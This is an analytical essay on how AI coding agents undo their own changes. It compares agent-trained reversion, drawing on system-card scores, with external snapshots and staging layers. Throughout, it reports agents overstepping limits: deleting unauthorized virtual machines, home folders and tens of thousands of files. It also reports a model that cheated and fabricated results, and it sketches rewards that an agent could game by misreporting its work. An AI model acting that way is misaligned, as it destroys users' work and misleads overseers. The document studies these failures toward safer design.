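The merged file, with a timeout of 30 and Ben as the contact, has never existed before, so it fails the equality test against the saved file. But it's clearly what the user and the colleague would want. Someone who holds the strict view could reply that the state boundary should have contained only the lines the agent changed, which the merge restores exactly.

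A text merge can still miss conflicts in meaning. If the colleague had added a note elsewhere in the file that backups rely on the 45-second timeout, the merge would change the timeout back to 30 seconds and keep the note.

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in databases. In one scenario, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the software then undid the agent's action by dropping the table. Both test databases looked exactly as they had before the agent acted, so this undo passes the equality test, but the new row was gone. When the software checked for later rows first, it left the table alone.

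One method tested for undoing a changed value was an update that restores the old value only if nobody has changed the row since the agent did. The update reversed the agent's change and kept the other edit when someone had edited a different row, but did nothing when someone had edited the same row.

In Git, an undo can remove the wrong person's work. After a contributor added a commit on top of the agent's, moving the branch back by one commit removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file survived on disk.

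Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of undo should check whether later work was preserved as well as whether the mistake was removed. OpenAI also measures preserved user work. In all of these experiments, the later edit was complete before the undo began, so they don't cover a colleague saving a file while the undo is running.

### When making it again is harmless

An agent can sometimes safely recreate a lost file without a saved copy. Suppose it deletes a folder of build outputs, the files a compiler produces from a program's source code. If the sources, compiler and settings are unchanged, the agent can run the build again and get files that do the same job. The deletion lost no information, because the sources and build instructions determine the outputs. Gray went further for temporary files, which he listed among the things that need no undo at all.

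Rebuilding is no longer harmless if someone had edited an output by hand, or if the build downloads the newest version of a library instead of the one it used before. The new files may also contain a different build date, which matters to anyone who checks them against a published hash. Most files that people write have no source to rebuild them from. In the settings-file example, the user's 12 new lines existed only in the file and perhaps in the agent's context.

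### Who accepts the substitute

Someone who holds the strict view can agree that a substitute is often the best available result, but objects when an agent decides this for itself and then reports that it has undone the action. The person affected has to know that the result is a substitute and should decide whether it's good enough. Waghmare and Sufi include part of this requirement in their class R2, since the principal has to accept the remaining difference. They add that having a refund command doesn't prove that all the consequences are limited.

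The wording in this field can hide the difference between restoring the earlier state and substituting for it. Chang and Geng describe the result of a failed workflow as a "coherently compensated return to the original state", but their flight agent cancels "with applicable fees". Their travel workflow also cancels first and asks the user to approve the revised plan afterwards. In the three-step booking, the traveler might have preferred to keep the flight and the hotel and take a bus. By the time the agent asks, the traveler has already paid the $50 fee, and the cheap fare may be gone.

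Asking before every cancellation would be slow, but the traveler could agree in advance to fees of up to $50. The agent could then act at once and report, "The train was full, so I canceled the flight and the hotel. The airline kept $50." The traveler gets the benefits of compensation and also the accurate report that the strict view requires.

Advance consent is harder to arrange when someone other than the user would bear the loss. Waghmare and Sufi define the principal as the actor whose authority and means of recovery are under assessment, and that actor may not be the person who bears the loss. A user might accept an undo that drops a table, but if a colleague has added a row to it, the agent needs to ask the colleague too.

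## The case for training agents to undo their own work

The other disagreement is about who should carry out the undo. One view is that a capable agent should do it itself, by keeping track of what it has changed and, when the user asks, reversing those changes without touching anyone else's. People do this without special software. For example, someone who wants to undo a morning's work on a shared report removes their own paragraphs and leaves their colleagues' in place.

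OpenAI has trained its models to undo their own work, and its system cards include scores for how well they do it. System cards are the documents OpenAI releases with new models to describe their safety tests.

### From leaving edits alone to taking them back

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex models, which write software, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the run. A simple request like "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can also lead an agent to run commands that delete files Git isn't tracking or discard uncommitted work.

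OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns a reward. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it didn't revert those edits during the run. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and adds that the Codex command-line program now prompts the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

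An agent could earn that reward by never reverting anything, so the reward doesn't teach it to remove its own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a further step, training agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave the same account a month later, but neither card describes the reward.

### The reversion scores

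The GPT-5.5 card gives three scores for four models, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

The first two columns come from tests on long runs that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so they don't show how often an undo fails in ordinary use. The third column comes from a separate test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids accidental damage.

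GPT-5.3-Codex avoided destructive actions better than GPT-5.2-Codex but almost never reverted its own work perfectly. Avoiding damage during a task and removing one's own work afterwards therefore seem to be fairly separate skills. OpenAI does not explain the result. A reluctance to revert anything, learned in the earlier training, seems an unlikely cause, because a reluctant model should have preserved more of the user's work than its predecessor, and GPT-5.3-Codex preserved less.

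The rise in perfect reversion from 0.18 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 0.52 for GPT-5.5 is probably real. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks or any margins of error, but even with only 100 tasks, a rise that large would be very unlikely to come from chance. The rise in preserved user work, from 0.53 to 0.57, is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

The scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't define them. "Perfect" implies a comparison with some earlier state, but the card doesn't specify whether that state includes permissions, untracked files or Git's staging area. OpenAI also doesn't explain who or what did the grading, whether each model had made the changes itself or taken over a recorded run, or how the models reverted the changes. They could have copied back saved files, used Git, or retyped the old text from context, so a perfect reversion could be a restoration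 or a reconstruction that happened to match.

The two reversion scores might also overlap in different ways. Suppose each is the share of the same set of runs that passed. Then the share of runs in which GPT-5.5 both reverted perfectly and preserved the user's work is at least

$$0.52 + 0.57 - 1 = 0.09$$

and at most 0.52. The higher figure is right if OpenAI calls a reversion perfect only when the user's work survives. Perfect reversion is the lower score for all four models, which fits that reading but doesn't prove it. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work in 43% of these runs.

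### Mistaking someone else's work for its own

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 on its employees' recorded coding sessions. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue the sessions from their opening portions, and it simulated responses from tools that relied on information outside the codebase. A monitoring model rated each continuation for misaligned behavior from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was slightly worse overall, though nearly all the problems were low in severity. The behaviors that increased by a statistically significant amount included "acting as though pre-existing work was its own".

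OpenAI gives no rate for this behavior and no example, and some of it may have been no worse than taking credit for a test that somebody else wrote. But the same mistake can ruin an undo. Let $A$ be the changes the agent made, $U$ the changes other people made, and $\hat{A}$ the changes the agent takes to be its own. The agent reverses everything in $\hat{A}$, which can go wrong in two ways:

- It leaves behind the changes in $A$ that it didn't recognize as its own.
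- It destroys any changes in $U$ that it wrongly included in $\hat{A}$.

Suppose an agent made 10 changes to a project and the user made 4. When the agent tries to undo its own work, it reverts 9 of its changes and 3 of the user's that it mistook for its own. Somebody can find and remove the agent's remaining change later, but the user's three changes may be gone for good if the user hadn't committed them. An agent that isn't sure whether a change is its own should therefore leave it alone and say so.

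After a long run, an agent can easily confuse its own changes with the user's. Git records an author for each commit but not for uncommitted changes, so the agent's edits and the user's edits look alike in a list of modified files. The agent also can't always rely on its context, because compaction may have dropped details of what it changed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related mistake from the company's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. A user had authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them, and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost.

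GPT-5.5 had the best reversion scores but confused ownership more often than its predecessor. The reversion scores come from tests closely related to the training, while the ownership result comes from ordinary work, and the training might not fully carry over there. There is little evidence for this, since OpenAI hasn't published reversion scores for ordinary work.

### What OpenAI measured next

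The GPT-5.6 card uses a different test, in which the model has to complete a difficult task in a workspace where OpenAI has placed user changes and data that are easy to overwrite.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

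The combined score is more useful because an agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing. If both scores are shares of the same runs, GPT-5.5 completed the task correctly in 50% of the runs where it overwrote nothing, and Sol in 53% of its own such runs. Sol overwrote something slightly more often, which offset its higher completion rate and left the two combined scores about equal.

OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and trained GPT-5.6 to manage without them so that it could work more independently. The card doesn't make clear whether GPT-5.5 had those instructions in this comparison. If it did, Sol's avoidance score is lower partly because Sol ran without them.

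OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a different test, with computer and browser tasks in workplace programs such as email and project management. Ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items make mistakes likely, but each task can be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra took a destructive action in 0.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.9%. After OpenAI added its usual policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for all four models it tested.

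In a separate simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 of Sol's. This category includes deleting cloud data without asking, but also many behaviors unrelated to deletion, such as using credentials without permission.

These results suggest that newer models cause less accidental damage, but they don't show whether the models can undo their own work. Neither the GPT-5.6 card's section on data-destructive actions nor the GPT-6 Astra card's section on alignment gives a reversion score. OpenAI has released several newer models since the one that scored 0.52 and 0.57, including those in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

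### A reward for restoring files

OpenAI hasn't published its reward for reversion, but it's possible to sketch one. Suppose an agent works on a practice project that starts from a clean commit. A simulated user edits some files, and the agent edits others. The trainer records a hash of every file before the run and logs every edit by the simulated user. At the end, the trainer tells the agent to undo its work and awards up to three points:

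- $H = 1$ if every file the agent changed has its original hash again and every file it created is gone
- $U = 1$ if all of the simulated user's changes are intact
- $T = 1$ if the agent's report is true, including whether it copied the old files back or rewrote them

The table compares the total with a reward that only checks whether the project's tests pass. It assumes that the agent's changes had broken a test and that no test depends on the user's edits.

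| What the agent does | $H$ | $U$ | $T$ | Total | Tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies saved files back and says so | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rewrites the files, loses a comment, and says it rewrote them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Does the same but says it restored them | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wipes everything since the last commit and says it removed only its own work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
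| Changes nothing and says so | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only the tests count, the first four agents score equally well, including the one that destroyed the user's work and the one that made a false report. A small penalty for extra steps, which a trainer might add to keep agents quick, could then lead training to favor reconstruction. To be able to restore files, an agent has to save copies before it edits anything, even in runs where nobody asks for an undo, whereas reconstructing them takes extra work only when someone asks.

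Say that saving copies costs 0.05 on average and rewriting costs 0.02, and that the tests pass 98% of the time after a rewrite. Rewriting earns $0.98 - 0.02 = 0.96$ on average, and restoring earns $1 - 0.05 = 0.95$. The agent learns to rewrite. Now suppose the reward depends on matching hashes and that a rewrite matches exactly 60% of the time. Rewriting earns only $0.58$, so the agent learns to save copies. I.e., what matters is how many of the mistakes in a rewritten file the reward can detect. (These numbers are invented.)

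The three-point reward has problems too. An agent that changes nothing gets two points, as many as one that makes an honest attempt. The trainer could make $H$ worth three points to encourage more effort, but then the agent that wipes everything would also get three, and would beat the agent that changed nothing. A better rule is to award the points for $H$ only if the user's work is intact:

$$R = 3HU + U + T.$$

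The agent that copies its files back now gets 5, and the one that wipes everything gets 0. The second agent would have got 1 if it had admitted what it did. This is a reason to keep $T$ separate, because an agent that has already destroyed something should still gain by admitting it.

The trainer also has to keep the hashes and logs where the agent can't change them, since OpenAI has seen GPT-5.6 Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. The hash check works neatly here only because the agent and the user edited different files. If both changed the same line, there may be no single correct version to compare with. The trainer would then have to decide what a sensible colleague would do, which might be to stop and ask.

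### A low failure rate is not a guarantee

The main objection to relying on training is that it makes mistakes rarer without ruling out any particular one. In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. On many systems, a setting called $HOME holds the location of the user's personal folder. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said the model had tried to point $HOME at a temporary folder and then deleted the personal folder by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this mostly happened when users had given the agent full access, with no sandbox (a restricted area for running commands) and no automatic review of commands before they ran.

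Sottiaux described "a handful of reports". In one, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that developers had seen the model delete entire production databases.

A handful of cases is compatible with a very low failure rate. But if a bad undo happens once in 10,000 attempts and a company's agents carry out 10,000 undos, the chance of at least one bad one is

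$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

A model that gets through 1,000 independent trials without a destructive action could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%. OpenAI similarly notes that seeing no failures in its tests of whether models respect restrictions doesn't establish that a model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

Another problem is that the agent undoing the mistake is the one that made it. If it was wrong about which folder $HOME refers to, it may be wrong again when it tries to repair the damage. And if it deleted the only copy of a file, it can't recover the exact contents, however skilled it is at undoing.

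### Undo tasks that need judgement

The best argument for training agents to undo their own work is that some undo tasks can't be done by copying bytes back, because someone has to work out who made which changes and which ones the user wants to reverse. Suppose an agent renames a function in 30 files, a colleague then writes a new file that uses the new name, and the user asks the agent to undo the renaming. Restoring the 30 files exactly would leave the colleague's file calling a function that no longer exists. A text merge would report no conflict, since nobody else has edited those 30 files. An agent that understands the code could change the name in the new file too, or ask the colleague first.

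Ownership can also change after an edit. If the agent drafts a paragraph and the user spends an hour improving it, the log will show that the agent wrote most of the words, but the user probably thinks of the paragraph as theirs. If the agent runs a formatting tool that changes the spacing of every line in a file, the log will list all of those lines as the agent's, even though the user wrote them.

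Users may also ask an agent to undo only part of a run. After 40 edits, a user might say, "Undo the login changes but keep the rest." The login changes may be scattered among the other edits, so restoring an earlier snapshot could also remove work the user wants to keep. The agent has to pick out the login edits and check whether anything it's keeping depends on them.

These examples make a good case for training agents to understand ownership, though GPT-5.5's scores show how far this training still had to go in the spring of 2026. They make a weaker case for having the agent produce the old text itself, because a tool can often copy that text once the agent has decided which edits to reverse.

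## The case for keeping undo outside the agent

A tool can copy old text back only if something saved that text first. The filesystem or the harness can save the prior state before every change, including changes the agent rates as safe. Recovery then doesn't depend on the agent's memory or its report of what it did.

One reason to keep undo outside the agent is that an agent can't reverse damage it hasn't noticed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports, from 2024 to 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. In the 152 reports where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the 180 reports where the chance of recovery was known, 31% of users could recover easily, for example with a Git command, 29% could recover with some effort, such as finding a backup, and 40% lost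 something for good. Most of the reports come from GitHub issues, and people probably post less often about mistakes they could fix in a minute, so these figures describe complaints, not ordinary use.

### Copy-on-write snapshots

Suppose a project has 10,000 files and the harness takes a snapshot after each of an agent's 100 commands. If it copied the whole project each time, it would write a million files. Copy-on-write avoids this by copying only what changes:

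1. To take a snapshot, the software records which version of each file is current. It doesn't copy any contents.
2. The snapshot and the working project share every file that nobody has changed since.
3. When the agent writes to a file, the software keeps the old version for the snapshot and stores the new version separately.
4. To go back, the software makes the recorded versions current again.

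If each command changes one file, 100 snapshots add about 100 file versions. This takes so little storage that a system can save a snapshot after every command, and nobody has to predict which command will go wrong.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues argue that a filesystem for agents should have four properties:

- visibility, so that the user and the agent can see what has changed so far
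- auditability, a full history of the session
- preventive control, which can stop an access before it takes effect
- corrective control, with which an agent can revert its own mistakes and a user can revoke any change

They built YoloFS, a layer on top of an ordinary Linux filesystem, to provide all four. It combines snapshots with a staging layer, which holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user commits them. (Staging in Git is different, because there the agent has already changed the file on the disk.)

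Take the 52-line settings file from the earlier example, and suppose the agent rewrites it with a shell command.

1. YoloFS puts the new contents in its own store and notes that the file's path now leads there. The original stays on the disk.
2. After the command, YoloFS adds a marker to a journal of changes. This marker is the snapshot. The agent gets a summary of every file that the command created, changed or deleted.
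3. The agent rewrites the file again. The stored version is older than the marker, so YoloFS keeps it and stores the newer version separately.
4. If the agent wants to go back, YoloFS replays the journal up to the marker, works out where each path led at that point, and switches to those versions. It keeps the abandoned ones too, in case going back was the mistake.
5. The user looks through the differences and either commits them or discards them.

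Discarding the changes gives the user an exact undo, because the original file stayed on disk unchanged. It still has the 12 uncommitted lines, the Windows-style line endings and the original permissions. Deletions can be undone the same way, because YoloFS only marks the path as deleted and leaves the file in place until the user commits.

Staging could also help an agent tell its own uncommitted edits from the user's. If the agent works through YoloFS and the user doesn't, the journal lists only the agent's edits.

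The protection ends at the commit, which makes the changes permanent. Staging also can't take back a secret that the agent has read and passed on, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens files outside the project.

### How well agents used the staging layer

Zhong and colleagues set up 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. A formatting command deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. They gave these projects to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS, and did not instruct it to look out for damage.

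Without YoloFS, the damage went through in 10 of the 11 projects. In the remaining project, the agent inspected the program first and asked the user. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage in the summary and reverted it in 8 projects. In one of those 8, it saw that a code-checking command had deleted two files, reasoned that this was unusual for such a tool, and reverted the change.

In the other 3 projects, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, an installation script had replaced the project's configuration with default values, and the agent took this to be a normal part of installing software. The user could still have rejected these changes before committing, but Zhong and colleagues didn't test whether users would. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so the summaries were short. In a large project, a build can change thousands of files, and a user might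 easily approve the list without noticing two harmful deletions.

Staging added little overhead. With YoloFS, Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks and needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 times without it. Reading and writing a large file ran within about 2% of normal speed.

### Saving running programs

Restoring a file doesn't affect a program that has already read it. Suppose a server loaded the settings file while it contained the agent's timeout of 45 seconds. After the undo, the timeout in the file is 30 again, but the server keeps using 45 until somebody restarts it.

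A process checkpoint deals with this by saving the running program. The software pauses the program and writes its memory, its position in the code and a list of its open files to disk. It can later load these and resume the program from that moment. The files have to be restored to the same moment, or the program's memory won't match the disk. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names CRIU and DMTCP as general tools for restoring processes, and DeltaBox as a system that restores both the files and the processes of an agent's sandbox. Connections to other computers remain a problem, since those computers haven't been restored to the earlier moment.

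### Restoring the agent along with its files

An agent's context can also be out of step with the files. Zhuang and colleagues' own system, AgentRewind, therefore saves the two together. Each time the model is about to make a decision, it records a checkpoint

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t),$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ is the state of the project folder. When the agent concludes that it's stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short note on what it has learned. AgentRewind restores the folder and the context to that checkpoint, adds the note to the context, and lets the agent continue. It doesn't run the earlier commands again, so it won't repeat a network request that one of them made.

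Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, completed with the full system and with parts of it missing.

| What happens when the agent is stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| It carries on from where it is | 62.2% |
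| AgentRewind restores files and context and adds the note | 87.8% |
| The same, but the files stay as they are | 43.9% |
| The same, but the context stays as it is | 65.9% |
| The same, but without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the context without the files was much worse than not rewinding at all, probably because the agent then works from an outdated description of the files. This matters for products, such as Claude Code, that let a user restore only the conversation.

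In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical image files, build a catalog, and leave six deliberately broken test files unchanged. A wrong setting made the catalog program overwrite the six files with valid ones. An agent that carried on after this made new broken files. The library rejected them, as it should, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run met 9 of 10 requirements. An agent that started again from scratch got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and after 26 restarts it met 8. An agent using AgentRewind went back to just before it built the catalog, kept its repairs, and met all 10.

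These results probably overstate the benefit for an ordinary user. In MettleBench, the agent learns the first requirement it has failed each time it submits its work, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to identify a stalled run. The gain was smaller on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also covers only the project folder, so changes to outside services stay in place.

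### What the agent may remember afterwards

Notes that an agent keeps through a rewind can cause mistakes, because the rewind can make some of them false. Suppose an agent moves a database to a new address, breaks something, and goes back to a checkpoint from before the move. A note that the database is at the new address is now false, but a note that the migration script deletes old tables unless you turn on backups is still true, and will stop the agent from making the same mistake again.

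In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) build a system around this distinction. Its memory survives a rollback and has four parts: the task's objective, facts about how the environment works, a history of what earlier attempts achieved, and an analysis of why the last attempt failed. None of these describes the current state, which the agent has to take from the restored checkpoint. If the agent found a key in an abandoned attempt, the history may record where the key was, but the agent has to pick it up again.

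They tested the system with three models on household tasks, science experiments (both in text simulations) and general research questions. Average success rose from 39.2% to 47.0% for the weakest model, from 62.9% to 69.4% for the middle one, and from 71.9% to 76.5% for the strongest, compared with the same models with no recovery method. On the science tasks they also tried each half of the system separately, using the middle model, DeepSeek-V3:

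| Recovery method | Science tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 67.9% |
| Rollback without lessons | 69.4% |
| Lessons without rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Rollback alone helped very little, perhaps because an agent that goes back with no memory of the failure tends to repeat it. But these figures compare keeping lessons with discarding them, and don't measure how much harm a stale claim would do.

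Better evidence of that harm comes from the servers that run the models. A server keeps a KV cache of intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test on seven model families in which calculations left over from an abandoned attempt changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text was no longer in the request, so anyone who checked the agent's context would have found nothing wrong. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps the cache after an attempt is abandoned.

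### Two deletions and where the copies were

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer has since deleted the post, and the details come from that one account.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test area, which contained 614 Windows directory links. These look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's live files. When the agent cleaned up the old test area, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.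 A French report, *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent had written, which didn't recognize the links.

The project was under version control, but the deletion also reached Git's stored data. Git could still list thousands of filenames and their hashes, but the files' contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and says Reddit users criticized the lack of a remote backup.

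The agent was honest about what had happened and told the developer to stop and read its message. That was no help in getting the files back. A staging layer might have been, since it would have listed 48,218 unexpected deletions before any of them reached the disk. (YoloFS itself runs only on Linux.)

The second case ended better. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*). Baude got the files back from Dropbox, an online storage service. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, credits Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

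Both users had a history of their files, but the developer's was on the same disk as the files, where the agent's script could delete it, while Baude's was on another company's servers. Synchronizing files to a server isn't enough by itself, because the service normally copies deletions too. Baude also needed the service to keep old versions and the agent to be unable to remove them.

YoloFS, a tool built for recovery, keeps its staged files and journal in a folder inside the project, so a program that bypassed YoloFS and deleted the project would delete them too. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness keep its approvals and audit log in a separate store that the agent can't modify. The agent also shouldn't have to clean up backups. In a case from August 2026, an agent trying to undo an error mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to the headline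 of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

One disadvantage of snapshots that an agent can't delete is that they still contain data the user has asked the agent to remove from a project, such as a password. Someone with more authority than the agent then has to delete those snapshots or let them expire.

### What the undo buttons leave out

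Many coding tools already have an undo feature outside the model, and users can't always rely on it. Zhong and colleagues examined the code and documentation of six tools in early 2026:

| Tool | What its rollback covers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Cursor, VS Code Copilot | Edits made with the tool's built-in file editor |
| Gemini CLI, OpenCode | Copies kept through Git |
| Codex CLI | No rollback feature |

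The gap in the first row is serious. Agents often use shell commands to move, copy and delete files, and shell commands account for 65% of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' collection. A rollback that tracks only the built-in editor's changes therefore misses the most common source of damage. Anthropic documents this limit for Claude Code, as the settings-file example showed.

For the tools that rely on Git, Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents running Git commands that permanently destroyed uncommitted work. In another case, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, which destroyed the checkpoints the user needed to restore them.

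Users of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, have complained that its undo feature failed. They report that in one case it had no effect after about 54 source files had lost their contents, and that in others it deleted files instead of restoring them. These complaints don't establish how often the feature fails, but they do show that moving undo out of the model doesn't make it reliable. Users who trust the feature may also take more risks than those who know they have no backup.

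These failures are evidence against particular designs more than against keeping undo outside the agent. A filesystem layer can record changes made by any command, while an editor's list covers only the editor's own edits. But like any snapshot, the layer can't recall a sent email, and restoring a whole folder can erase later work.

### Little research on rollback

Researchers have paid much more attention to how agents store and use information than to how they recover from mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27, or 6%, offered any form of rollback, the fewest of the ten stages counted.

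Even the figure of 27 is generous, because it combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider the last the most important and the rarest. They don't claim to have found every relevant work, and their survey centers on agents' memory, so it may underrepresent research on filesystems.

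They also found that the benchmarks where rollback would matter most don't score it. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, check whether an agent took the right action, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one. An agent that saves a copy before each change scores no higher on either than one that saves nothing, as long as both finish the task. MettleBench scores an agent on whether it meets the task's requirements, so a restored file counts only when a requirement depends on it.

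## How closely a model's reconstruction matches the original

If nobody saved a copy, an agent can only try to rebuild what it changed. The closer these reconstructions come to the original, the stronger the case for accepting them as substitutes and the weaker the case for automatic snapshots. How close they come depends partly on how good the model is, but also on what information has survived, which a better model can't change.

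### When nobody can work out the earlier state

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the configuration contains only the 60, so judging from the configuration alone, the old value could have been 30 or 45. There might also have been no timeout setting, in which case the right way to undo the change is to delete the setting.

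As with two files overwritten by the same text, a procedure that looks only at the later state, $S_1$, can't tell which prior state to return to, so it has to guess. If there are $k$ equally likely candidates, it's right $1/k$ of the time. In general, the best it can do is pick the most probable candidate:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid S_1) \le \max_{s} \Pr(S_0 = s \mid S_1).$$

A capable model can often guess the original value. If it fills in this program's default of 30 seconds, and 90% of users keep the default, it will be right for those users but wrong for everyone who had deliberately chosen another value.

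To do better than guess, the agent needs a record that distinguishes the candidates, such as a snapshot, a log entry or an old tool result in its context. That record has to exist by the time of the action. Ding and colleagues conclude that if the software doesn't create one, nobody can implement rollback "even in principle".

Sah and colleagues had a language model write 600 changes to a simulated harness, each with one program to save what an undo would need and another to carry out the undo. In 197 cases, the change worked but the undo failed their tests. In 143 of these, the language available for writing the two programs couldn't handle the kind of state involved, such as the order of a chain of filters. After Sah and colleagues extended the language, the model produced a working undo for 142 of the 143. The extension added both new things to save and new ways to restore them, so the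 result doesn't show how much each addition helped.

### Why a model can miscopy text it has seen

A copying program writes the same bytes it reads, while a language model retypes a file one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary before choosing each one. The correct token usually scores far above the rest, but this isn't guaranteed.

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce text from their context: passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, and random strings that looked like security keys. The models' main mistakes were writing a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage and copying past the point where they should have stopped. Mistakes clustered where the correct token's score was close to that of the highest-scoring alternative.

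A model's reconstruction can lose details that are odd but intended. Suppose a settings file contains the misspelled name "recieve_timeout" because the program that reads it uses the same misspelling. A model reconstructing the file could easily write "receive_timeout" instead, which would break the program.

Larger models also miscopy text, at least when it's repetitive. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One task was to copy strings of 128 to about 4,000 characters made from just two symbols, and another was to turn 200 to 500 measurements into a Python list. Every model failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although all of them fitted easily in its context window. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

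Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A model could keep track of its position and write the 500th token of the original as the 500th token of the copy. Or it could look at the last few tokens it wrote, find the same sequence in the original, and write whatever came next there. The second method can fail if the sequence occurs in many places, because the model may continue from the wrong one. Wen and colleagues think models use a mixture of both methods. In one test, they repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 tokens and then flipped some tokens at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly.

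The inputs were deliberately repetitive, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary files. But many configuration files contain nearly identical blocks. If a file has 20 server entries and only the twelfth has a different retry limit, a model that relies on matching could easily give the twelfth entry the usual limit.

All of this assumes that the text is still in the agent's context, which compaction may have reduced to a summary.

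### How small copying errors add up

As an illustration, suppose a model copies each token correctly with probability $p$, and that its errors are independent. The chance of a perfect copy of $n$ tokens is $p^n$. With 99.99% accuracy and a file of 5,000 tokens, this is

$$0.9999^{5000} \approx 0.61.$$

The model makes only one mistake per 10,000 tokens, but about 39% of its copies contain at least one.

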